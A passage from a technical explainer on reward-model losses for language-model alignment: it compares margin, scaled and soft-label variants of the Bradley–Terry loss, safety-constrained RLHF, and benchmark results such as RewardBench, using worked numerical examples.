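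Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI make a practical case for separate rules in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024). They found that labellers with vague instructions fell back on their own habits. For users at risk of self-harm, some labellers preferred answers that gave a US hotline number, which is useless in other countries. The team instead wrote narrow statements, such as "the response contains a short apology", and had a language model judge whether each was true of an answer. They needed only 518 hand-labelled answers to tune the judging prompts, and developers can change a rule without relabelling a dataset.

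The model trained with these rules scored 97.1 on a combined measure of safety and usefulness, compared with 91.7 for the one trained on human safety labels and 95.8 for the one trained on helpfulness alone. It outscored the model trained on human labels mainly by refusing fewer harmless requests.

Mu and colleagues add the rules' weighted results to the helpfulness score, and fit the weights so that the total ranks a set of example answers correctly. This makes the safety score more precise, but the rules are not an absolute prohibition because a large enough helpfulness score can still outweigh them. The method also needs an accurate judge model. The largest one was right about 94% of the time and the smallest only 44%.

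Safe RLHF comes closer to a prohibition, but it limits only average cost, so a few very harmful answers can still get through. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) shows the same problem in simulated robots, where a few runs can far exceed the limit. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the assistant meets the limit, but the limit still applies only to the average.

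*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compares the new assistant's whole distribution of costs with that of a reference model. Ideally, the new assistant would exceed any given cost no more often than the reference does. This condition depends only on the order of the costs, so saturation can't weaken it. But it compares costs across prompts, so a different shift for each prompt could weaken it.

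The condition they use in training is looser. They sort each model's costs from lowest to highest, compare the two lists rank by rank, and add up the improvements, ignoring ranks where the new assistant is worse. If costs fell by 1 for the best nine-tenths of answers and rose by 5 for the worst tenth, the total improvement would still be 0.9. To reduce this problem, developers can put more weight on the worst answers. Chittepu and colleagues report that their method produces less harmful answers than Safe RLHF, with similar helpfulness.

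The two camps hold similar positions, because a limit on average cost is also enforced by weighing reward against cost. Training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost, and raises λ for as long as the assistant exceeds the limit. In the letter example, the lawful letter scores higher whenever λ is above 4/3. With a limit, the developer doesn't have to guess λ. But the same λ applies to every kind of harm, so someone still has to set the relative costs of different harms. If the cost model gives an overdose a cost of 4 and a rude reply a cost of 3, three overdoses count the same as four rude replies.

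Whitfill and Slocum's approach can't express an absolute prohibition either. Their continuity axiom implies that if a developer prefers G to M and M to C, some small enough chance of C is worth taking to get G instead of M. A developer who would accept no chance of C needs a rule outside the reward. Training can't provide one, because the KL-penalised optimum gives a probability above zero to every answer the starting model could produce, however low its score. Only a filter that checks finished answers can block C outright, and only if it detects the overdose.

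It makes sense to have such filters enforce clear prohibitions and let the reward handle risks that the assistant has to weigh against benefits. The reward then needs information about the size of those risks and benefits, which the winner of a comparison doesn't provide. Labellers can provide it by stating an amount. Whitfill and Slocum's labellers reported that this took them only 6% to 10% longer than just picking the better answer.

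## How do margin, scaled and soft-label losses use preference strength?

The plain Bradley–Terry loss has no place for the preference strengths that many datasets contain. Three modified losses do, and each puts the rating in a different position. For a pair whose preferred answer leads by a gap of Δ, they are

Margin loss = −log σ(Δ − m)

Scaled loss = −w · log σ(Δ)

Soft-label loss = −q · log σ(Δ) − (1 − q) · log σ(−Δ)

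The margin loss subtracts a number m from the gap, and the scaled loss multiplies the plain loss by a weight w. The soft-label loss replaces a certain label with a target probability q below 1. Developers choose m, w and q by hand for each preference strength. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, set the three losses side by side with these values:

| Preference strength | Margin m | Weight w | Target q |
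|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly (or much) better | 3 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Better | 2 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | none | 0.65 |

Meta, which introduced the margin loss for its Llama 2 reward models, also tried a smaller set of margins: 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

### What a margin adds

A margin delays saturation. The gradient weight of the margin loss is 1 − σ(Δ − m), where Δ is the reward gap and m is the margin. With a margin of 3, a pair with a gap of 3 still has a gradient weight of 0.5, compared with 0.047 under the plain loss.

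To find where the gap settles, suppose that a share p of labellers prefer answer A to answer B, and that all of them give the same preference strength, so every label has the same margin. The average loss is −p · log σ(Δ − m) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ − m). Its derivative is zero where

p/(1 − p) = (1 + e^(Δ−m)) / (1 + e^(−Δ−m))

With m = 0 the right-hand side simplifies to e^Δ, which gives the log-odds again. Solving the equation for other margins gives these gaps:

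| Share preferring A | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 3.10 | 5.08 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 | 7.58 |

When most labellers agree, the margin adds roughly its own size to the gap. When the majority is narrow, the margin increases the gap by a larger proportion. With a margin of 3, a 60–40 split produces a gap of 2.32, which the sigmoid maps to 91% agreement. A developer who uses a margin therefore can't convert the gaps into forecasts of what labellers will choose.

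If every labeller prefers A, the gap that minimises the loss is still infinite, so the gap reached depends on when training stops. In the simple model of training used earlier, the gap Δ after t steps with margin m satisfies Δ + e^(Δ−m) = t + e^(−m). For large t, Δ is close to m + log t. After 152 steps, the gap is 5.0 without a margin, 6.0 with a margin of 1 and 8.0 with a margin of 3.

In the paracetamol example, labellers mark G (the correct dose) "slightly better" than M (the rambling answer) and "significantly better" than C (the tenfold overdose). After 152 steps, M scores 6 points below G and C scores 8 points below G. This 2-point gap between M and C equals the difference between the two margins in the developer's table. After 22,000 steps, M and C are 11 and 13 points below G, so the gap between them is still 2 points, but the ratio of their distances from G has fallen from 1.33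 to 1.18.

The formula allows m to be larger than 3. In the earlier example of an assistant that sometimes misremembers the dose, the gap between the correct dose and the overdose needed to be about 100 points. With m = 100 and 99% agreement, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 104.6. The margin loss can therefore represent severity if someone supplies a number for it.

### Margins without a reward model

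The same idea works in direct preference optimisation (DPO), where the score of answer y is β · log[π(y)/π₀(y)], the same quantity as in the KL penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) subtracts an offset from the gap between the two answers' scores. The offset is a constant α times an increasing function of the difference in quality between the answers, so α = 0 gives ordinary DPO.

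This offset can come from measures other than a labeller's preference strength. Amini and colleagues computed it from automatic ratings of sentiment or toxicity for some tasks, and from people's quality ratings for summaries. A developer with a good measure of harm could use that instead. When β is small, even a small offset changes the assistant a lot if training reaches it, because the odds between two answers depend on the gap divided by β.

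Amini and colleagues also interpret the margin using a model of noisy labellers. If a labeller perceives each answer's quality with Gumbel noise, σ(Δ − m) is the probability that the preferred answer seems better by more than m. A label of "significantly better" with a margin of 3 then means that the labeller perceived the preferred answer as more than 3 units better.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that the margin, scaled and soft-label losses all lack a model of how people choose a preference strength. The Gumbel reading only partly supplies one. Suppose two answers are equally good and the margin is 3. A and B each have a 4.7% chance of seeming better by more than 3, and the model doesn't specify what labellers do in the other 90.5% of cases. The ratings also overlap, since a perceived lead of more than 3 is also a lead of more than 1. A complete model would give each rating its own range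 of perceived leads, and it could learn the boundaries from data. Afsharrad and colleagues also point out that a developer who sets the values by hand has to choose new ones whenever the rating scale changes.

### What a weight adds

Wang and colleagues, who built the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset, introduced the scaled loss. If every label on a pair has the same weight w, the derivative of the average loss is w · (σ(Δ) − p). This is zero when σ(Δ) = p, so the weight doesn't change the best gap. When 90% of labellers prefer G, the best gap is 2.20 whether the weight is 1 or 10.

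On a unanimous pair, the weight makes the gap grow faster. The gap satisfies Δ + e^Δ = 1 + wt, so a weight of w eventually adds log w to the gap, which is 1.1 points for a weight of 3 and 2.3 for a weight of 10. A margin of 3 adds 3 points, which would take a weight of about 20. Adding 100 points would take a weight of more than 10^43.

The weight matters more when pairs compete for the same network parameters. Wang and colleagues compare weighting a pair to sampling it several times, so a "much better" pair with a weight of 3 counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs. Slight preferences make up about 43% of the pairs with a clear winner in their data, but only 20% to 27% of the total weight once the weights of 1, 2 and 3 are applied. Wang and colleagues expect this to make training more robust, because labellers make more mistakes when the difference is small.

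In *INF Outcome Reward Model*, Yang, Qu and Tan (2024) had GPT-4o rate the preference strengths in a public dataset of about 80,000 comparisons. They then replaced the weights 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 3 and 10, which improved their model. With these weights, one "much better" pair counts as much as ten "slightly better" ones, but the loss doesn't require a gap ten times as large. On isolated unanimous pairs, the gaps differ by only about 2.3 points.

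The formula also multiplies every pair's loss by a constant α. Under plain gradient descent, this has the same effect as a higher learning rate, so only the ratios between the weights affect which pairs influence the model most.

### What a soft target adds

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (Gunter et al., 2024) introduced the soft-label loss for Apple's reward models. Apple's labellers chose among the same four preference strengths as Meta's, and Apple found that soft labels worked better than margins.

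The derivative of the soft-label loss is σ(Δ) − q, so the loss is smallest when the gap Δ equals log(q/(1 − q)). The targets 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 give gaps of 2.94, 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62. These gaps are finite even when every labeller agrees, and training for longer doesn't widen them. If a pair with a target of 0.95 reaches a gap of 5, the soft-label loss pulls the scores together with a gradient of 0.043, whereas the plain loss would still push them apart with a gradient of 0.0067.

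The strongest rating thus caps the gap. An overdose and a page of gibberish would both end up 2.94 below G if every labeller marked G "significantly better" than each. But a cap on the gap doesn't prevent the loss from separating C from M, as a comparison after 152 steps shows:

| Loss | M below G | C below G | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Margin, m = 1 and 3 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.33 |
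| Scaled, w = 1 and 3 | 5.0 | 6.1 | 1.1 | 1.22 |
| Scaled, w = 1 and 10 | 5.0 | 7.3 | 2.3 | 1.46 |
| Soft-label, q = 0.75 and 0.95 | 1.1 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Soft labels produce the smallest gaps and by far the largest ratio. The ratio is what matters when developers adjust β to keep the KL divergence near a target. When β is fixed, the differences matter too.

The cap applies to a single pair, and a chain of comparisons can exceed it. In the earlier example, an editor polishes a clumsy but correct answer five times. If labellers mark each version "slightly better" than the one before and compare no other pairs of versions, the original ends up 5.5 points below the final version. That is almost twice as far as the overdose is below G.

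A developer could set q by measuring how often a second labeller agrees with ratings of each strength. The best gap would then be the log-odds of agreement, which the plain loss would also reach with many labels for every pair. Soft labels set this way make up for having too few labels per pair, but the gap still measures agreement and contains no separate information about harm.

Developers can also combine a soft target with a margin. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) uses soft labels for ambiguous preferences and adds an adaptive margin to the loss for all the data, because soft labels alone didn't help the model distinguish similar answers. If the margin applies to both terms of the soft-label loss, the equation for the margin loss still holds, with q in place of p. A target of 0.95 and a margin of 3 then cap the gap at 5.89, about 3 points higher than the soft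 target alone.

### Penalties on right and wrong orderings

Wang and colleagues compare the plain, margin and scaled losses on eight cases. The model orders the pair correctly (a positive gap) in four of them and incorrectly in the rest. The last column shows the soft-label loss for the same cases, with targets of 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.95 for "much better".

| Gap Δ | Preference strength | Plain | Margin | Scaled | Soft-label |
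|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Slightly better | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 3 | Much better | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 1 | Slightly better | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 1 | Much better | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| −1 | Slightly better | 1.31 | 2.13 | 1.31 | 1.06 |
| −1 | Much better | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 | 1.26 |
| −3 | Slightly better | 3.05 | 4.02 | 3.05 | 2.30 |
| −3 | Much better | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 | 2.90 |

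Of the three losses, only the soft-label loss penalises overconfidence. For a "slightly better" pair, the loss is higher at a reward gap of 3 than at a gap of 1, even though both gaps rank the responses correctly.

Wang and colleagues prefer the scaled loss to the margin loss for two reasons. For the worst mistake, where the model misorders a "much better" pair by 3 points, the scaled loss is about 50% higher than the margin loss. The margin loss is also as high as 2.13 when the model already orders such a pair correctly by 1 point, and they warn that this could lead training away from correct predictions.

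Training follows the gradient of the loss, however, rather than its value. For the correctly ordered pair that worries Wang and colleagues, the margin and scaled losses have similar gradients (0.88 and 0.81), and both push the gap in the right direction. The margin loss can therefore spoil correct predictions only indirectly, through parameters that other pairs share. On the worst mistake, the scaled loss has nearly three times the gradient of the margin loss (2.86 against 1.00).

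The losses differ mainly in how they distribute the gradient among pairs. Across the eight cases, pairs in the wrong order receive 84% of the total gradient under both the plain and scaled losses, but only 66% under the margin loss. The scaled loss shifts gradient from weak preferences to strong ones. The margin loss does this too, but it also shifts gradient from pairs in the wrong order to pairs already in the right order.

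### The same choice in structured classification

Researchers faced this choice long before language-model assistants, when they trained classifiers whose outputs have many parts. A program that predicts the grammatical structure of a sentence, for instance, can get one branch wrong or the whole tree. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, let a number L measure how bad each wrong output is, and describe two ways to use it. For one wrong output that scores Δ below the correct one, the penalties are

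Margin rescaling = max(0, L − Δ)

Slack rescaling = L · max(0, 1 − Δ)

Margin rescaling corresponds to the margin loss and slack rescaling to the scaled loss, but both rescaling methods use a hinge function instead of the smooth log-sigmoid.

Suppose a disastrous output with L = 10 already scores 5 below the correct one, while a slightly wrong output with L = 1 scores 1 above it. Margin rescaling gives the disastrous output a penalty of 5 and the slightly wrong one a penalty of 2, so the larger penalty goes to an output that the classifier wouldn't choose. Slack rescaling gives penalties of 0 and 2. Choi, Meshi and Srebro (2015), in *Fast and Scalable Structural SVM with Slack Rescaling*, warn that margin rescaling may divert training from the cases where the classifier errs. Wang and colleagues criticize the margin loss for a similar reason.

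Tsochantaridis and colleagues add that margin rescaling is sensitive to the units of L. Under slack rescaling, a developer can undo a doubling of every L by halving the constant that weighs errors against regularisation, but under margin rescaling they would also have to rescale the features. Similarly, in reward models, doubling every weight in the scaled loss acts like a higher learning rate, but doubling a margin from 1 to 2 raises the reward gap that minimises the loss at 90% agreement from 3.10 to 4.08.

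Choi and colleagues note that slack rescaling is often more accurate, but that margin rescaling became far more popular because it is easier to compute. A structured classifier has to search a huge set of possible outputs for the one with the highest penalty. Each pair used to train a reward model has only one rejected answer, so the scaled loss is as easy to compute as the margin loss.

The objection to margins is strong for a classifier, which only has to put the correct output first. It is weaker for a reward model, because reinforcement learning averages the scores and weighs them against each other. A developer who wants the overdose answer to score far below the rambling one needs a loss that keeps widening the gap after the order is right. Widening the gap uses up training effort, so the choice of loss depends on whether the scores will be used for ranking or as amounts.

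### One strong preference against four mild ones

So far every labeller of a pair has given the same rating. The losses differ more when a few labellers feel strongly and the rest only mildly, as with the assistant for college applicants. Suppose the 80% majority marks leaving out the Pell Grant "slightly better" and the 20% who need it mark mentioning it "significantly better". A positive gap favours leaving the grant out:

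| Loss | Best gap |
|---|---|
| Plain | 1.39 |
| Margin, m = 1 and 3 | 2.11 |
| Soft-label, q = 0.75 and 0.95 | 0.45 |
| Scaled, w = 1 and 3 | 0.29 |
| Scaled, w = 1 and 10 | −0.92 |

The margin loss makes the minority's position worse. A label's gradient can't exceed 1, however large its margin, so four mild labels outweigh one strong label and then widen the reward gap by their own margin. With one label of each kind, the strongly preferred response scores 1 point higher.

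The scaled loss acts as a weighted vote. Its best gap is log(0.8/(0.2 · w)), where w is the weight on the minority's labels, so the minority wins once w is above 4. Weighting only some labels can therefore reverse the order, even though weighting all labels equally doesn't change the best gap. This could protect the students who need the grant, but it would also give more influence to labellers who exaggerate.

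Developers often merge the labels for a pair before training. Wang and colleagues took the three most similar ratings of each pair and rounded their average to a whole number. If four labellers mildly prefer one response and a fifth strongly prefers the other, the three most similar ratings are all mild, so the strong one is dropped and no loss can recover it. However, removing outliers, together with discarding pairs on which the remaining ratings still differed widely, raised a standard measure of agreement between labellers from 0.49 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement.

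### Why zero is still arbitrary

The margin, scaled and soft-label losses depend on the scores only through the gap, since the margin, weight and target come from the label. Adding c(x) to every score for a prompt doesn't change the gap, so these losses are shift-invariant, like the plain one. DPO with an offset is also shift-invariant, because any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out.

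For example, suppose G, M and C score 2, −1 and −6, with margins of 1 for G over M and 3 for the other two comparisons. The margin losses are 0.127 for G over M, 0.127 for M over C and 0.007 for G over C. Adding 100 to every score leaves these losses unchanged, because a margin applies only to the difference between two scores. C can therefore score 94 even with a margin of 3 in both of its comparisons.

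In the model card for *Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward*, Wang and colleagues' best reward model, NVIDIA warns users not to compare scores across prompts, even though the model's training included the scaled loss.

Using preference strength can raise the score of a forbidden answer. Suppose labellers mark the vague threatening letter "significantly better" than the one that names a workplace and a date. Under the plain loss, they scored 4 and 1. If the margin widens the gap from 3 to 6 and the scores move freely, their average stays at 2.5, so the letters end up at 5.5 and −0.5. The vague threat is now 3.5 points above the correct paracetamol dose, up from 2. Pairs of unsafe answers were common in Meta's safety data.

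Apple's labellers compared pairs of answers and also graded each answer separately for following instructions, conciseness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Gunter and colleagues used these grades to regularise reward-model training, and Apple's next report, also called *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), describes a similar approach. Like the safety labels discussed earlier, such grades can fix the reward's zero point only if the loss ties them to the score itself.

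## Have hand-set margins made reward models better?

Setting margins by hand from preference strengths has raised reward models' accuracy by about half a percentage point or not at all. The scaled loss has raised it slightly more. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. It doesn't depend on how far apart the scores are, so it can't show whether an answer that recommends a tenfold overdose scores further below a good answer than a rambling one does.

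### Half a point for Llama 2

Meta tested the margin loss when it introduced it in 2023. It trained three versions of the Llama 2 helpfulness reward model and measured their accuracy at each preference strength:

| Preference strength | No margin | Small margins | Large margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
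| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| All pairs | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The small margins ranged from 1 for the strongest preferences to 0 for the weakest, and the large ones from 3 to 0.

Margins helped most on "significantly better" pairs, where the large margins raised accuracy by 1.6 points. Meta thought accuracy on these clearly different answers mattered most for the assistant. On the weakest preferences, the large margins lowered accuracy slightly. These pairs have a margin of 0 in both versions, so the change must come from chance or from the effect of other pairs' margins on the shared network weights.

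The overall gain is small, so sampling error matters. Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each of its 14 batches of labels, so the test set had at most 14,000 pairs, and the standard error of a single accuracy figure is at least 0.4 points. Differences between the versions are more reliable than single figures because all three ranked the same pairs, but the 0.1-point difference between small and large margins is still too small to interpret.

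Even without margins, accuracy rose from 54.5% on the weakest preferences to 79.1% on the strongest. A reward model trained with the plain loss therefore learns some information about how much better one response is than another.

Meta also found that margins pushed scores towards the extremes and split them into two clusters, and that larger margins had a stronger effect. It warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such shifts and recommended more work on calibration. The split is an odd result for a method meant to grade differences, because mild slips and catastrophic answers could both end up in the lower cluster.

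### A margin that needs no ratings

In *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, Qin, Feng and Yang (2024) began with a similar experiment, but had GPT-4 sort pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset into four preference strengths. Margins based on GPT-4's labels raised a reward model's accuracy on the HH-RLHF test set from 60.8% to 61.7%.

They then dropped the ratings and took the margin from the reward model's own scores. Their method computes the average score gap in each batch of 128 pairs. Pairs with a gap below that average get the average as their margin, and the rest get the loss without a margin.

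The method improved accuracy in all 30 combinations of five reward models and six datasets. On average, the smallest model, with 410 million parameters, gained 2.1 points, the largest, with 7 billion, gained 0.4, and the three in between gained 0.5 to 1.1. About half of the smallest model's total gain came from HH-RLHF, where its accuracy rose from 58.9% to 65.2%. Qin and colleagues note that the method may help less as models grow.

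A margin can therefore raise accuracy without any information about preference strength. This makes Meta's half-point gain harder to interpret, since some of it may come from the margin pushing poorly separated pairs further apart, regardless of the ratings.

Using the batch average as the margin could even make the scores less sensitive to severity. Suppose the average gap in the batch is 5, and the scores are as before: 2 for G (the correct dose), −1 for M (the rambling answer) and −6 for C (the overdose). G leads M by 3, which is less than the average, so that pair gets a margin of 5 and its gradient weight rises from 0.047 to 0.88. G leads C by 8, so that pair keeps the plain loss and a gradient weight of 0.0003. Training then lowers the harmless answer's score while barely changing the overdose's.

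### Llama 3 drops the margin

Meta removed the margin from its next generation of reward models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes the decision to "diminishing improvements after data scaling" but gives no figures, so it is unclear whether the gain vanished or only became too small to justify keeping the margin.

Meta still asked labellers for preference strengths, on a four-level scale from "significantly better" to "marginally better", but it trained only on pairs from the top two levels. This amounts to a scaled loss with weights of 1, 1, 0 and 0. It also limits the margin's effect, because Llama 2's margins for those two levels differed by at most 1. If Meta applied the same filter when it tested the margin, the ratings could hardly have made much difference.

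Llama 3's data included some information, in another form, about how much better one answer was than another. For some prompts, labellers edited the preferred answer to improve it, which gave a ranking of edited over chosen over rejected. As with the chains of comparisons discussed earlier, fitting this ranking tends to make the reward gap between the edited and rejected answers larger than the gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

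The margin was also less useful given how Meta used the scores. For each prompt, Meta typically sampled 10 to 30 answers and kept the highest-scoring one. It trained the assistant on the answers it kept, then used DPO. Neither step depends on how far apart the reward model's scores are.

Meta did use the size of the scores in one case, when it filtered training data and treated examples in the top quarter of reward-model scores as high quality. This compares answers to different prompts, but neither the plain loss nor the margin loss makes scores comparable across prompts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* notes that these scores often disagreed with quality ratings from a Llama model, and Meta kept an example if either method rated it highly.

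### Three losses on the same data

The cleanest comparison comes from Wang and colleagues, who built HelpSteer2-Preference. They trained reward models with the plain, margin and scaled losses on the same 6,766 pairs, using Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct as the base. They also repeated the comparison from a different starting point, a regression model that they had already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in per cent:

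| Starting point | Loss | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Plain | 91.5 | 97.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |
| Base model | Margin | 91.5 | 98.0 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 94.8 |
| Base model | Scaled | 92.7 | 97.8 | 83.5 | 93.2 | 96.0 |
| Regression model | Plain | 92.7 | 98.9 | 82.9 | 93.7 | 95.4 |
| Regression model | Margin | 93.0 | 98.3 | 83.8 | 94.0 | 95.8 |
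| Regression model | Scaled | 93.7 | 98.0 | 85.7 | 94.3 | 96.7 |
| Regression model | No further training | 93.0 | 97.2 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |

When training started from the base model, the margin loss raised safety accuracy by 4.1 points but lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on reasoning and 1.8 on Chat Hard, a set of trick questions and subtly different answers. The safety gain is about 30 of RewardBench's 740 safety pairs, too many to explain by the choice of test pairs alone. But the gain nearly disappeared when training started from the regression model, where the three losses were within 0.6 points of each other on safety. The regression model had scored 94.6 on safety before any training on comparisons.

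The scaled loss has performed better. It beat the plain loss by 1.2 points when training started from the base model and by 1.0 when training started from the regression model, and it was the only one of the three losses to improve on the regression model. Wang and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each loss, so the scaled loss's larger average weight is unlikely to explain its lead.

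They credit the scaled loss with making the best use of preference strength. But the scaled loss also gives less weight to slight preferences, which are more error-prone, and this reduction in label noise could explain the result just as well. In a separate test, they added back the 10% of tasks on which labellers' ratings had differed most. The best scaled model's score fell from 93.7 to 92.7, so removing noisy labels had raised the score about as much as changing the loss did.

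All of these figures involve some luck, because each is the best of up to twelve RewardBench scores. Wang and colleagues tried three learning rates for each loss, tested up to four saved versions of the model at each rate, and reported the highest score. When they removed 42 prompts that might overlap with RewardBench and retrained the scaled model, its score fell from 93.7 to 93.3. That drop of 0.4, which could be due to the overlap or to chance, is larger than the margin loss's lead of 0.3 over the plain loss from the same starting point.

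Wang and colleagues also put the three losses into DPO and tested the resulting assistants on three benchmarks in which a language model judges the answers:

| Assistant | MT-Bench (1 to 10) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) | Arena Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 |

The researchers call the scaled version the best, but the evidence is weak. The AlpacaEval scores have standard errors of about 1.7 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena Hard extend about 2.7 points either way. The scaled version's clearest lead is on MT-Bench, which they also used to choose between checkpoints. Switching from DPO to reinforcement learning with their best reward model had a much larger effect, raising the Arena Hard score to 85.0.

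### The same margin for every pair

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tested seven alternatives to the plain loss on about 80,000 pairs, with a 27-billion-parameter base model. None of them used preference strengths. The plain loss had the highest RewardBench average, although several others came within half a point. Four of the eight losses show the trade-offs:

| Loss | Overall | Chat | Safety |
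|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 93.8 | 95.8 | 92.0 |
| Hinge, max(0, m − Δ) | 93.3 | 94.1 | 92.6 |
| Margin squared error, (Δ − m)² | 92.3 | 90.2 | 93.3 |
| Cross-entropy on single scores | 87.6 | 74.9 | 94.0 |

The squared-error loss is lowest when every pair has a gap of exactly m. A reward model that fitted it perfectly would put the rambling answer and the overdose answer the same distance below G. The squared-error loss still beat the plain loss on safety by 1.3 points, or about ten pairs, so a higher safety score isn't evidence that the gaps reflect severity.

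The cross-entropy loss is −log σ(r(preferred)) − log(1 − σ(r(rejected))), so it isn't shift-invariant. It pushes the score of every preferred answer above zero and the score of every rejected one below. That suits safety data in which the preferred answer refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies. In ordinary chat, the rejected answer is often acceptable and only a little worse, which probably explains why chat accuracy fell to 74.9%.

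The choice of data mattered more than most of these changes. With the plain loss, the same base model scored 88.1 after training on a public collection of about 700,000 pairs and 93.8 after training on the team's own selection of 80,000.

### What open recipes use now

Most recent open work on reward models uses the plain Bradley–Terry loss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls it the default for training reward models on pairwise preferences. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used it for their own reward models in *RewardBench 2*, and *Skywork-VL Reward* (2025) used it for a reward model for images and text.

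The Skywork-VL team excluded pairs of equal or nearly equal quality, because the plain loss uses only which answer is better, and that is ambiguous in such pairs. Like Meta with Llama 3, they used the size of a preference to choose the training pairs. Once a pair is in the training set, the loss doesn't take into account how much better the preferred answer is.

Some developers weight pairs for reasons unrelated to preference strength. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses weights to correct biases. It starts from a reward model trained with the plain loss on the Skywork data, estimates how each training pair affects the model's reliance on surface cues, turns those estimates into one weight per pair, and retrains the model. The weighted loss has a formula similar to that of the scaled loss.

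Some reward models still use ratings to set margins. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) lists the open reward model UltraRM alongside Llama 2 as having done so. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* borrows INF-ORM's weights for a comparison model: 10 for pairs of a good and a bad answer, 3 for pairs one quality level apart, and 1 for pairs at the same level. The paper calls this a loss "with margin", but the weight multiplies the loss, so it is a scaled loss. Reports that a "margin" helped therefore need to be checked against the formula.

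Other researchers want margins that aren't set by hand. *Act-Adaptive Margin* (2025), citing Qin and colleagues, objects that the plain loss treats all pairs alike, however much the two responses differ in quality.

### What the benchmarks count

*Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, which checks only the order of the two scores in each pair. Suppose one model scores G, M and C at 2, −1 and −6, and another scores them at 2, 1.9 and 1.8. Both would get full marks because they rank all three pairs correctly, even though the second model gives the overdose almost the same score as the correct dose.

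The safety items don't compare harms with each other either. In 490 of the 740 pairs, the better answer refuses a request that the assistant should refuse. In the other 250, the prompt is harmless but contains words that sound dangerous, and the better answer helps. A reward model can get every item right even if it scores instructions for a serious crime no lower than an offensive joke.

RewardBench 2 is harder, because the reward model has to score the one right answer above three wrong ones. Most safety prompts still only require it to pick out a single good response, and the order of the three bad ones doesn't count. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted results well when a reward model was used to pick the best of several answers. The scores predicted reinforcement learning results less reliably, because a reward model could do much worse there if it came from a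 different model family than the assistant.

One part of RewardBench 2, the Ties subset, does test the size of gaps between scores. It has 102 prompts with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Every correct answer should outscore every incorrect one, and the gap between the lowest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring incorrect one should be larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring correct answers. If "red" scores 3, "green" 2.5 and "brown" 2.2, the order is right, but the gap between "green" and "brown" is only 0.3, smaller than the 0.5 between "red" and "green".

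This usefully tests whether a real difference outweighs an arbitrary one, but it doesn't compare a mild error with a serious one. The published scores also don't show that using preference strength helps. INF-ORM, trained with the scaled loss, scored 86.2 on Ties, while Malik and colleagues' plain-loss model scored 88.3. Both build on 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, but their training data differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

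Researchers sometimes leave out the Ties subset. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) and *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) both test language models that must pick a single winner from four answers, so Ties doesn't fit their set-up. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) uses five benchmarks, including RewardBench 2, and they also mainly test whether a model can identify the better answer.

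### Comparing gaps with preference strength

A more direct test is whether larger gaps go with stronger preferences on new pairs. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) ran this test for DPO in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models had scored every answer, and measured preference strength as the difference between two answers' scores. With six random seeds per method, they compared plain DPO, a fixed margin of 1, margins equal to the score differences, the scaled loss, and two versions of their own method.

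In their method, a labeller judges which of two preferences is stronger, and the current reward gap for the weaker preference becomes the margin for the stronger one. Suppose G's reward is 5 higher than both M's and C's, and the labeller judges the preference for G over C to be stronger. The G–C pair then gets a margin of 5, which raises its gradient weight from 0.0067 to 0.5, so training starts to separate the overdose from the rambling answer. The team caps the margin to keep training stable.

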